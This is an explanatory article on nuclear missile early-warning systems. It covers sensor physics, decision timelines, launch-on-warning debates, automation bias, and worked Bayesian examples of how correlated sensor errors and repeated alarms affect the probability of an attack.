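# Automation bias and the checking of sensor data in nuclear early warning

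## What early-warning systems detect and how much time they leave

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers, communication links and crews that a state uses to detect and assess a missile attack. Nuclear-armed states build these systems because a long-range missile travels between continents in about half an hour, so a government that wants to react before the warheads land must learn of the launch within minutes. Almost nobody in the chain can see the missile itself. Crews, commanders and political leaders work from sensor data that computers have already filtered, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of checking the evidence oneself. How thoroughly anyone can check the evidence depends on what the sensors register and how many minutes are left.

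The United States built its early-warning network in stages. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, begin with the line of 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada completed around the Arctic Circle in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which those radars could not detect. The US Air Force finished a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and added satellites in the 1970s. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)* reports that the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain gave about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM, and that satellites could extend that to as much as 27 minutes.

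### What the sensors register

A ballistic missile burns its motors only at the start of its flight and coasts the rest of the way. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a Russian missile burns for four to seven minutes. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, states that large boosters emit hundreds of kilowatts of heat in the short-wave infrared. Satellites can detect this heat from very far away, and according to the study, it would be virtually impossible for an attacker to hide.

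Clouds and water reflect sunlight in the infrared, which makes it harder for satellites to distinguish a missile's exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the satellites of the Defense Support Program, the first US series, dealt with this. Their detectors respond only in narrow bands around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb light. Sunlight reflected off low cloud crosses the lower atmosphere twice and loses most of its strength in these bands. A missile's exhaust is largely hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, so it shines most strongly in the same bands. Using these bands delays detection, because the lower atmosphere also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 km, which takes a typical ICBM about a minute.

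The satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of roughly 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth and measuring it in squares about 1 km wide. Electronics on board subtract the slowly varying background and pass on only signals above a preset threshold. The system then compares each bright square with the same square in the previous and next sweeps, because a real missile will usually have moved on between sweeps, while most natural glints will have barely shifted. A single sweep would not be enough, because it covers more than a hundred million squares, and even a false-signal rate of one in a million would produce over a hundred false signals every ten seconds.

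According to the Office of Technology Assessment, analysts can use the data left after this filtering to get an accurate count of launches almost at once, the types of missile (by comparing brightness with records of test flights) and the approximate launch sites. After several more minutes of observation, they have a very rough idea of the targets, perhaps enough to tell an attack on the missile silos of the central United States from one that also includes the coasts.

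Radar emits radio waves and measures their echoes from solid objects, so it can track a warhead coasting through space after the missile's motor has burned out. But it cannot detect objects below the horizon. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, a think-tank chapter on missile defence, treats the curvature of the Earth as a built-in limit and one reason states place radars far forward. If the bending of radio waves in air is ignored, an object 100 km up comes into a radar's line of sight at about 1,100 km, and one 1,000 km up at about 3,700 km. A missile from the Russian interior therefore flies for some time before any radar in Greenland or Alaska can detect it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected radars near the United States to report perhaps 15 minutes after launch, though with a much better forecast of where the warheads would fall.

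Satellites detect a motor's plume, and radars detect an object's position and speed, but neither sensor measures what a missile carries or why someone fired it. CSIS notes that the early-warning radars the United States has upgraded for missile defence have little ability to distinguish one object from another. Forden and colleagues recount that in 1995 Russian radars tracking a Norwegian research rocket could establish only that its altitude and speed resembled those of a US Trident submarine missile. Intent is even harder to determine. If an attacker deliberately spared certain targets as a signal, early satellite data would not show that those targets had been spared.

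Early-warning systems may not detect some weapons at all. Cruise missiles fly low and follow no predictable arc, and Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, note that their infrared signature is weak compared with a ballistic missile's. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably go undetected until they reached their targets. A lack of detections is therefore good evidence against a mass ICBM launch, but poor evidence against a stealthy cruise missile attack.

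### The timeline for an intercontinental missile

Blair, a former US missile launch officer, set out the sequence for a Russian ICBM attack on the United States. A condensed version follows.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume; the data go straight to several command centers |
| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
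| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and the likely deaths |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity by code; the Pentagon transmits the order |
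| 20–22 | Missile crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

Detection, assessment and briefing take the first ten minutes. Giving the order, sending it and launching the missiles take another ten, from minute 17 to minute 27. That leaves seven minutes for the president to decide, since only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King’s Weapons*). The secretary of defense and the generals may be on the line, but by Blair's account they listen unless the president asks for their views.

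The US system relies on dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. On this schedule, the second source, radar, reports while the president is already deliberating. If the radars reported at minute 15, a president who waited for them would have two minutes left.

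Other published figures differ partly because they measure different things. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, allows five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves 25. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) allows two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones, which leaves 28 or 18. Detection, assessment and briefing take up some of the remaining time in each case. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best.

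That last gap is real, and it depends heavily on how late an order can go out. In a 1975 report published by the National Security Archive (2019), the research institute RAND expected Minuteman ICBMs to reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If the first detonation comes at minute 27, the deadline is minute 20, three minutes later than Blair's, and the president has ten minutes. All of these estimates are reconstructions from outside the president's emergency conference, and they agree on little beyond the order of magnitude.

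### Missiles from submarines

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time of an ICBM, according to the Congressional Research Service, which would be about 15 minutes. Blair's steps would fill that flight and leave no time for deliberation. The satellite detects the plume at minute 1, crews report their confidence at minute 4, and the briefing ends at minute 10. The steps from the president's order to the first launch take about five more minutes, so the first US missiles would leave their silos as the warheads landed. Reaching the president at minute 4 instead of minute 9 would free up to five minutes. Meanwhile, coastal radars would forecast the impact points within minutes of the missiles' approach.

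Russia's position was worse when Forden and colleagues examined it in 2000. A Trident launched from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected it. One launched from the Pacific could arrive with no warning, because the radar fence had a gap and no working satellite covered that ocean.

Shorter flights are possible in principle. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles flown on a lower path would have flight times comparable to the time bombers need to escape and ICBMs need to launch. They found that existing US and ex-Soviet missiles were physically capable of flying such paths. However, the CIA (1982) had seen no evidence of a Soviet programme to do this, and thought that the missiles, their guidance and the submarines' fire control would all need extensive modification or redesign. The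 shortest flight times are therefore better treated as a lower limit than as the times to expect in an attack.

Submarine missiles matter most for decision-makers. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) calls an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrisome threat for decision time. Submarine missiles could also remove doubt about whether an attack was real, because their warheads could explode on US soil well before the ICBMs arrived. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that natural events are very unlikely to mimic a nuclear detonation.

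### Launch on warning and its critics

These calculations apply only if a government wants to fire before it is hit. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before the first warheads land. The more common US term is "launch under attack", which Lewis defines in nearly the same way. The option exists because silos cannot move, so an enemy with accurate missiles can target them. A government that waits may lose the missiles inside, along with the command system that would order their use. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, released by the National Security Archive, already favoured firing on warning as the military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. War on the Rocks dates the posture's adoption to 1979.

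China has come to a similar idea from a different starting point. Richter and Tom trace its "early warning counterstrike" posture to a long-standing worry that a small arsenal might not survive a first strike. If China can launch its missiles quickly, fewer of them have to survive an attack.

Critics object that the option means a sensor error could cause a war. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and a president who had launched missiles in response to one of them within the half hour would have started the war that the system exists to prevent. Lewis adds that nobody can recall the order once it has gone out. According to an earlier page of the National Security Archive, Blair long argued that both the United States and Russia keep their land-based missiles on a dangerous hair trigger.

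Defenders of the missiles' alert status reject the phrase "hair trigger". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* argues that the missiles are only responsive, meaning that they can launch within minutes of a presidential order. This is a fair description of the hardware, but it does not answer the complaint about the president's seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service brief offers a better defence. It argues that the president can wait, that submarines at sea and bombers in the air might well survive, and that no president would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The disagreement is then about how a president would behave. A president can wait, but doing so may mean losing the land-based missiles, and the briefers will say so.

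### Which states have such systems in 2026

The United States, Russia and China all use infrared satellites and large radars to detect long-range missiles. The US satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, whose deployment began in 2011. The Congressional Research Service describes a successor series as a transition to larger numbers of satellites in lower orbits. Cortino and Murphy list radars in California, Alaska and Massachusetts, and on allied territory in the United Kingdom and Greenland. Richter and Tom cite the Pentagon's December 2025 assessment that China has infrared satellites and several large radar stations.

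Russia's early-warning coverage has been the most uneven. In 2000 most of its warning satellites had failed or were drifting, and Forden and colleagues quoted a US estimate that the rest could provide warning for at most 17 hours a day. Russia has since built new radars, and in 2015 it began launching a new generation of satellites, so that account describes a low point rather than the present network.

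### False alarm, missed attack and automation bias

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none. A missed attack is a real attack that the system fails to detect, or that people detect and dismiss. Both terms describe how a warning compares with the facts, while automation bias describes how a person responds to the warning. Psychologists distinguish two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong alarm because the machine raised it, without weighing the other evidence. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm, although other signs point to an attack. An officer who believes an alarm after checking it is not showing automation bias, even if the alarm later proves false. Neither is an officer who has reasons to disbelieve an alarm, as the Soviet officer who judged a satellite alarm false in 1983 did.

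The second form is easy to overlook because these systems are silent nearly all the time. That silence is also useful. Forden and colleagues argue that the most important function of the US satellites so far has been to assure leaders that no missiles were in the air. But that assurance depends on coverage. In 2000, Russia's satellites could not observe the US missile fields for at least seven hours a day, and during those hours their silence carried no information about those fields.

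Designers can make false alarms rarer, but the system then usually misses more attacks, as the threshold in the satellite's filter illustrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that background readings follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a faint missile adds 3 to the reading. With the threshold at 2, about 2.3% of background readings set off a signal, and the filter misses about 16% of missile readings. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false signals to about 0.13% of background readings, but the filter then misses half the missile readings.

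Better detectors can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. If the missile added 6 to the reading instead of 3, for example, a threshold of 3 would keep both error rates at about 0.13%. A second look at the same square also helps, but it takes time. How a state balances the two errors depends partly on which it fears more. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on artificial intelligence. Unlike US military analysts, the writers worried mainly about false negatives, the equivalent of missed attacks.

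## Why more readings, arriving faster, may not confirm an attack

A sensor's error rates measure how often it raises an alarm during an attack and how often it does so when nothing is happening. But a commander who sees an alarm needs to know how likely an attack is, given the alarm. That also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, and on almost any day an attack is very unlikely.

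Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that connects these quantities, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 are the same as a probability of 10%. The rule is:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if an attack is under way, divided by its probability if none is. A reading with a ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability of an attack, one with a ratio below 1 lowers it, and one with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

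### One alarm on a quiet day

All the numbers in the example used from here on are invented. Suppose the prior probability of an attack in a given ten minutes is 1 in 10 million. A satellite raises an alarm in 99% of real attacks and in 1 of 10,000 quiet ten-minute periods. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900. Multiplying the prior odds by 9,900 gives odds of roughly 1 to 1,000, so the probability of an attack after one alarm is about 0.1%.

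Counting cases gives the same result. Ten million ten-minute periods last about 190 years. On these numbers, they contain one attack, which almost certainly sets off the alarm, and 1,000 false alarms, or about five a year. An officer who hears one of these 1,001 alarms cannot tell from the alarm alone whether it is the real one.

People often overlook this effect of the base rate, which is how frequently an event occurs before any evidence is considered. Lecturers at the University of Illinois illustrate it with traffic. Suppose an asteroid strike would certainly cause a jam on the local motorway. If the probability of a strike is 1 in 100,000 and the probability of a jam is 1 in 100, a driver stuck in a jam should put the probability of a strike at 1 in 1,000.

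The alarm is still strong evidence, since it raised the estimated likelihood of an attack almost 10,000-fold. It was not enough to confirm an attack because one was so improbable to begin with.

### A hundred repeats and one independent sensor

Suppose the satellite sends a hundred more readings and all of them are alarms. If the cause is a failed component that keeps reporting a launch, each new reading would be an alarm whether or not missiles were in the air. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of an attack stays at 0.1%. Doubling the data rate would produce two hundred alarms without changing that probability. A person who wrongly multiplied the odds by 9,900 for each reading would reach 91% at the second alarm and 99.999% at the third.

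Repeated readings help against brief errors, which is why satellites compare one sweep with the next, but they don't help against errors that persist. If half of all false alarms vanish by the next reading and the other half persist, repeated alarms can at most double the probability of an attack, to 0.2%, however many there are. If only 1% of false alarms persist, the maximum is about 9%.

If a radar with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellite's, the second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by another 9,900. The probability rises from 0.1% to about 91%. On average, the radar would match only 0.1 of the satellite's 1,000 false alarms.

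That result holds only if the two sensors' errors are completely independent. If the radar also raises an alarm in 10% of the cases where the satellite is wrong, its likelihood ratio falls to 0.99 divided by 0.10, or 9.9, and the probability of an attack reaches only about 1%. This can happen even if the radar, taken alone, is still wrong in only 1 of 10,000 quiet periods. It loses almost all its value as a check because some of its mistakes coincide with the satellite's.

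### How sensors come to be wrong together

Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault or event misleads several sensors or displays at once. The main defence is dual phenomenology, the use of sensors that detect different physical signals. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, thought this defence reassuring given what governments would use the warnings for. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may deceive an infrared detector but returns no radar echo. Stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites watch from different angles, protects less well. The two satellites are unlikely to catch the same glint, but both can detect the heat of a large oil or gas fire.

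Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental war between the United States and Russia, identifies two kinds of false alarm that using sensors based on different physics does not prevent. One comes from faults outside the sensors, such as the faulty computer chip behind the US alarms of 1980. The other comes from real events that produce readings like those of an attack on both sensors. The satellite detects a research rocket's hot plume and the radar detects its solid body, so both reports are correct, and the mistake is to conclude that someone is attacking. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms came from a harmless rocket, the 10% overlap in the example would arise without any equipment failing.

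Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, judged simultaneous false alerts from satellites and radars very unlikely in normal circumstances. He was less sure about the system as a whole, arguing that the more complex a system becomes, the less certain its designers can be that they have foreseen every way it might fail and that their assumptions about independence are correct. Backup components add complexity, which brings new sources of error.

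Carter reached a similar view in a 1987 chapter, which Hayes (2018) summarises and quotes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time, unless they shared a way of failing. He was more worried about partial failures, which leave a commander with a mixture of true and false data. He wrote that "conflicting sensor data are not an aberration, but the norm in the warning system". Too many sensors might therefore increase both false alarms and missed attacks, because they produce more disagreements and need more processing. The example partly supports his view. If radar data often fail to match satellite data when everything is working, a mismatch is weak evidence against an attack.

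A crisis can also be a common cause of several false alarms. Borning recounts a night in November 1956, during the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when US headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The reports came from different places, but tension makes people watch more closely and interpret what they find as hostile. Four alarming reports in one night are therefore less of a coincidence than they seem, and multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were unrelated would overstate the danger.

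### Double counting in a fused picture

Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' data into one picture or assessment, can count the same evidence twice without anyone noticing. For example, a command center might receive a satellite reading directly and also receive another center's assessment that already includes that reading. Software that removes duplicate messages would keep both, because the assessment is a different message even though it relies on the same reading. *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014), a mathematical paper on sensor networks, treats "no double counting" as the main property a fusion method should have.

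For example, suppose two centers each estimate a missile's position with a variance of 4 square kilometres, or a typical error of 2 km. The standard method for combining estimates with independent errors adds the inverses of the variances (1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2), which gives a combined variance of 2 and a typical error of about 1.4 km. If both centers used the same radar data, however, the real error is still 2 km. Combining a hundred such copies would give a calculated error of 200 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes the result of the same mistake in that field as overconfidence.

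The standard remedy when nobody knows how the errors are related is covariance intersection. For a single coordinate, with estimates x_A and x_B and variances P_A and P_B, the method is:

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × [ω·x_A/P_A + (1 − ω)·x_B/P_B]

Here x is the combined estimate, P is its variance, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1, which the user normally chooses to minimize the remaining uncertainty. Because the two weights add up to one, two copies of an estimate count as one. For the two centers above, 1/P is 1/4 whatever the weight, so the typical error stays at 2 km, as it would with the hundred copies.

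Combining two estimates can still improve on both if each is more accurate in a different direction. Positions on a map need covariance matrices instead of single variances, but the arithmetic is simple when the errors along the two axes are unrelated. Suppose one center has a variance of 1 from east to west and 16 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 1.9 in each direction, while assuming independence would give 0.94. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through a similar symmetrical case and accepts the larger variance because the estimate remains sound when the correlation is unknown. The method protects only against unknown correlation between the two centers' errors. If a center has understated its own error, the combined variance will be too small as well.

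*State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic, because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. A comparable rule for alarms would raise each likelihood ratio to the power of its weight before multiplying. Two alarms with a ratio of 9,900 each would then count as one, and the probability of an attack would stay at 0.1% even if the radar were independent and the correct probability were 91%. A warning system that applied such a rule to all its readings would rarely be overconfident, but it would dismiss real attacks.

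A better answer needs some knowledge of what the sensors share. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe fusion with no knowledge of the correlation as a mature field and fusion with partial knowledge as an active area of research. Early warning is the second, harder case. Engineers know that a satellite and a radar work on different physics, and they know which computers and links carry both sets of data, but they do not know every fault that could affect both.

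### The same alarm in a crisis

If a severe crisis between the two states has raised the prior probability of an attack in a given ten minutes to 1 in 10,000, one satellite alarm raises that probability to about 50%. On these numbers, ten thousand ten-minute periods, or about ten weeks, would contain on average one attack and one false alarm.

| Readings | Calm: prior of 1 in 10 million | Crisis: prior of 1 in 10,000 |
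|---|---|---|
| One satellite alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| The same alarm, repeated 100 times by a persistent fault | 0.1% | 50% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, with a 10% overlap in errors | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite and radar alarms, fully independent | 91% | 99.99% |

An officer who believes an alarm more readily in a crisis is therefore not necessarily showing automation bias, because the political situation is evidence and should count. But in a crisis, officers also lose a reason to doubt a false alarm. Carter thought the false alarms of 1980 were unimportant in themselves, partly because the international situation was calm, and warned that a less obvious malfunction at a tenser time could be more troublesome. In the table, a pair of alarms with a shared cause gives a 1% probability of attack on a calm day and 91% in a crisis, although the equipment and the fault are the same.

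The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the US and Canadian warning center, once formally considered the political situation when judging whether an attack was under way. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. Blair saw a danger that crisis fears and one false alarm could together convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

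The example supports him. The crisis raises the prior a thousandfold, while a radar alarm, if independent, multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. Intelligence plus one sensor alarm gives a 50% probability of attack, which is too low for high confidence, while alarms from two independent sensors in calm conditions give 91%. An officer might also count the crisis twice, by interpreting an ambiguous signal as a missile because of the tension and then citing the tension as separate support for the warning.

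*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), which contains that appendix, models a similar relaxation of standards. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar indications in normal times, but accept just one in a crisis to leave more time to decide. They acknowledge that analysts disagree about what the two states actually do. A higher prior can in principle justify requiring less evidence, but on the numbers used here it makes up for only about a tenth of what an independent radar would have contributed.

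### Silence as evidence

An empty radar screen is also a reading. Suppose that, during the crisis, the satellite has raised its alarm and enough time has passed that the radar would have detected a real attack with 95% probability, but the screen is empty. The screen would be empty in 5% of real attacks and almost always if there were no attack, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.05. The probability of an attack falls from 50% to about 5%.

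An empty radar screen becomes stronger evidence against an attack as time passes. While the missiles would still be below the radar's horizon, the screen would be empty whether or not there was an attack, so it is not evidence either way. If there is a one-half probability that the radar would have detected an attack by now, an empty screen lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 33%.

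An empty radar screen is also evidence against an attack only if the equipment works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the radar or its data link has failed without anyone noticing. The screen would then be empty in 14.5% of real attacks instead of 5%, and seeing an empty screen would lower the probability of an attack only to about 13%.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, apply this reasoning to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. US listening stations last attributed radio signals to the Japanese carriers on 26 November 1941. They heard nothing from the carriers for the next ten days, and naval intelligence concluded that the ships were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model revises the carriers' probable position every twelve hours. It sets the probability of radio silence at 80% whether the carriers were in home waters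 or in most parts of the open Pacific. The probability is much lower near the Japanese-held Mandate Islands, where US analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. The silence was therefore evidence against some positions, but analysts could not use it to tell whether the fleet was in home waters or on its way to Hawaii.

The model also allows for broken equipment. It gives the two listening stations a 70% and a 90% chance of working, and if both are out, silence carries no information. The estimated probability of an attack on Oahu within seven days rose with each silent period but was only 2.5% on 6 December. Blum and Paté-Cornell stress that the inputs are their own and that the exercise is illustrative. The model may give too much weight to the later silences because it treats each one as new evidence about the fleet's position, even though a single order to stay off the air would explain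 them all.

A sensor outage differs from an empty screen because an attacker might have caused it. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD considered sabotage and jamming serious enough to justify treating an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a positive indication of attack. Whether that is sensible depends on how often sensors fail on their own. Suppose half of all attacks would begin with a sensor going dark, and that this also happens in 1% of quiet ten-minute periods. The likelihood ratio is then 50, so an outage alone would raise the probability of attack during a crisis from 0.01% to about 0.5%. Treating the outage as equal to a satellite alarm would overstate the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 200.

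### What waiting buys, and when faster data helps

On Blair's timetable, the first radar reading comes about ten minutes after the satellite's. A satellite that sweeps every ten seconds takes about 60 more measurements in that time. If a persistent fault caused the alarm, those measurements leave the crisis probability at 50%. The radar reading is worth waiting for because it is a new test, which can raise the probability to 91% or more or lower it to about 5%.

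Waiting also leaves less time for deliberation, and against a submarine-launched missile there may be none to spare. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the analyst compares at each step the expected loss from warning now with that from waiting for the next signal, given how long the response needs. Faster processing helps if it leaves time for an independent check that would otherwise come too late. But meeting a latency target only makes a reading arrive sooner, without changing its likelihood ratio.

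The best argument for faster data is that it can help test whether a detected object is a missile. Each new position of a moving object adds evidence rather than repeating the last reading, because it could have failed to fit a missile's path. A stationary fire, for example, will not follow a ballistic arc. More frequent measurements can therefore establish sooner that an object is moving, how many objects there are and where they will land.

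In the calm-day case where the satellite and the radar have both raised alarms and their errors overlap, the probability of an attack is 1%. If the projected path ends on home territory in 99% of attacks and in 1 in 1,000 of these false alarms, a track that ends there raises the probability to about 91%, while one that ends elsewhere lowers it to about 0.01%. Russian practice is consistent with the idea that a longer track can partly replace a second sensor. According to a Russian account cited in the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, a missile-attack signal may rest on radar data alone, but with somewhat stricter criteria and a longer tracking time than when a satellite has detected the launch directly.

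The number of missiles is also useful evidence, since an attacker trying to destroy an arsenal would be very unlikely to launch only one. But Barrett notes that Russian leaders might read a single missile as the start of an attack with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that damages electronics. Barrett adds that a similar fear apparently explains why the Norwegian rocket of 1995 received high-level attention.

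A third kind of sensor, which detects nuclear explosions, can add evidence that neither infrared nor radar provides. According to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a flash at the end of an infrared track makes a strike unambiguously nuclear. Carter described sensors, then planned for navigation satellites, that would detect visible light, X-rays and electromagnetic pulses. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a characteristic double peak of light, and comparing the light's arrival times at several satellites would locate the explosion to within a fraction of a kilometre. The sensors would supply this evidence 10 to 20 minutes before the Soviet ICBMs arrived, but only after the first submarine-launched warheads had exploded.

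Tracks are good evidence against glints and random faults, which seldom resemble a coherent attack. Carter cites the erratic pattern of the 1980 data as a reason nobody mistook them for a plausible attack. Tracks are weaker evidence against simulated data, like the test data behind the 1979 alarm, which are designed to depict an attack and may contain convincing tracks. More frequent updates would then make the picture look more complete without making it more accurate.

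### Why the real numbers are so uncertain

Nobody can measure a sensor's detection rate in a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one, so operators use substitutes. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports that NORAD evaluated its system on other countries' live missile launches. A sensor would need about 300 consecutive detections to support a detection rate of 99% with 95% confidence. Even those detections would usually be of single missiles fired in peacetime, without jamming or attacks on the sensors.

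If a sensor detects fewer attacks than assumed, its alarm is still almost as strong evidence of an attack, but its silence is much weaker evidence against one. If the satellite detected 90% of attacks instead of 99%, the probability of an attack after one alarm would still be about 0.1%. If the radar had an 80% chance of detecting an attack instead of 95%, its silence in a crisis would lower the probability of an attack from 50% to about 17%, not 5%.

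False alarms happen, but the published counts are hard to interpret. In the US system, missile display conferences were the routine calls that followed a first indication, and threat assessment conferences were a more serious stage. For 1977 to 1983, Barrett and colleagues give between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. Marsh objects to earlier researchers who treated every missile display conference as a false alarm, because NORAD's own definition was different. She adds that the number could grow because sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, or the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. None of these changes would mean the equipment had become less reliable.

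The overlap between two sensors' errors is the hardest figure to establish, and it has the largest effect on the probability of attack. Even ten years without a shared false alarm would not show whether the errors are fully independent or overlap slightly. In the example, the satellite produces about 53 false alarms in that time. If the radar matched none of them, we could rule out an overlap of 10% with reasonable confidence, but by the usual statistical standard an overlap of about 5.5% would still be possible. With full independence, two alarms on a calm day give a 91% probability of attack. With an overlap of 5.5%, they give about 2%.

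The prior is also uncertain, because there is little evidence to base it on. In a study of how well the risk of nuclear war can be estimated, Johns Hopkins APL, a US research laboratory, found that judgements about deterrence usually rest on intuition and not on a combination of the best available methods. The abstract of *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls probabilities based on so little evidence "fuzzy" and raises the question of how uncertainty about the probabilities themselves should affect a prudent decision. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how likely leaders would be to launch in response to a serious false warning. For calm periods they had one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket, in which Russia did not launch. From that case they derived a range of possible probabilities with an average of one in three. For crises they had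 no cases, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Such estimates can still show which assumptions an answer depends on, and a government can respond by looking for hidden links between its sensors. But they cannot provide a record from the conditions that matter most. Borning noted in 1987 that, as far as the public knew, the US and Soviet systems had never been on high alert at the same time. Almost all the evidence on false alarms comes from calmer periods, when crews had more reason to doubt a warning and fewer real military movements to confuse with an attack.

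## How a warning is checked, step by step

Before US officers tell the president that an attack is under way, they check the alarm in a series of steps. The most detailed public account is Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page document that US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The US government released a redacted copy in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request from the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the instruction at length. Hayes, who directs the institute, notes that newer versions may have replaced the instruction and the computers and links it describes, but he thinks the main design still holds.

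The instruction covers two kinds of warning. Homeland missile warning, which US documents call strategic missile warning, concerns attacks on a state's own territory. Theater missile warning alerts forces in a region to shorter-range missiles. The same infrared satellites and Colorado ground station serve both. Hayes quotes rules on how operators release, announce and withdraw a report, but only for theater warning. These rules match an earlier USSTRATCOM directive, *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), almost word for word. The rules for homeland warning may differ.

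### From a hot spot to a possible missile

Suppose an infrared satellite registers a bright, moving source of heat over Siberia. The first step, detection, is to distinguish a possible launch from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, the sun's glare and interference. Filters and the comparison of successive sweeps do much of this automatically. Marsh, who timed each stage in her 1985 thesis, allowed 30 seconds after launch for a "quick look" report that something might be a missile, and two minutes for an initial report with the probable launch point and direction. The 30-second figure looks optimistic, because a typical ICBM needs about a minute to climb to where the satellites can detect it.

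People then test the innocent explanations. In Marsh's account, NORAD's Missile Warning Center calls the sensor site to ask whether its displays show the same event. The Space Center checks the event against the catalogue of objects in orbit, which then had more than 4,000 entries, and the Solar Center reports any solar activity. These checks can expose a glint or a passing satellite. The call to the sensor site can also expose a fault in the command center's own computers, because the site's displays would not show the event. It is less useful against a faulty sensor, whose false signal may appear on the site's displays too. Even with these checks, according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

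The next step is discrimination, in which crews use a launch's location and direction to judge whether it threatens someone. The instruction defines a missile threat as any missile event that could threaten North America, areas within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, allies or national security interests. Crews rule out a rocket heading away from all of these. In Marsh's model, the crew makes this judgement in about 30 seconds, roughly two and a half minutes after launch.

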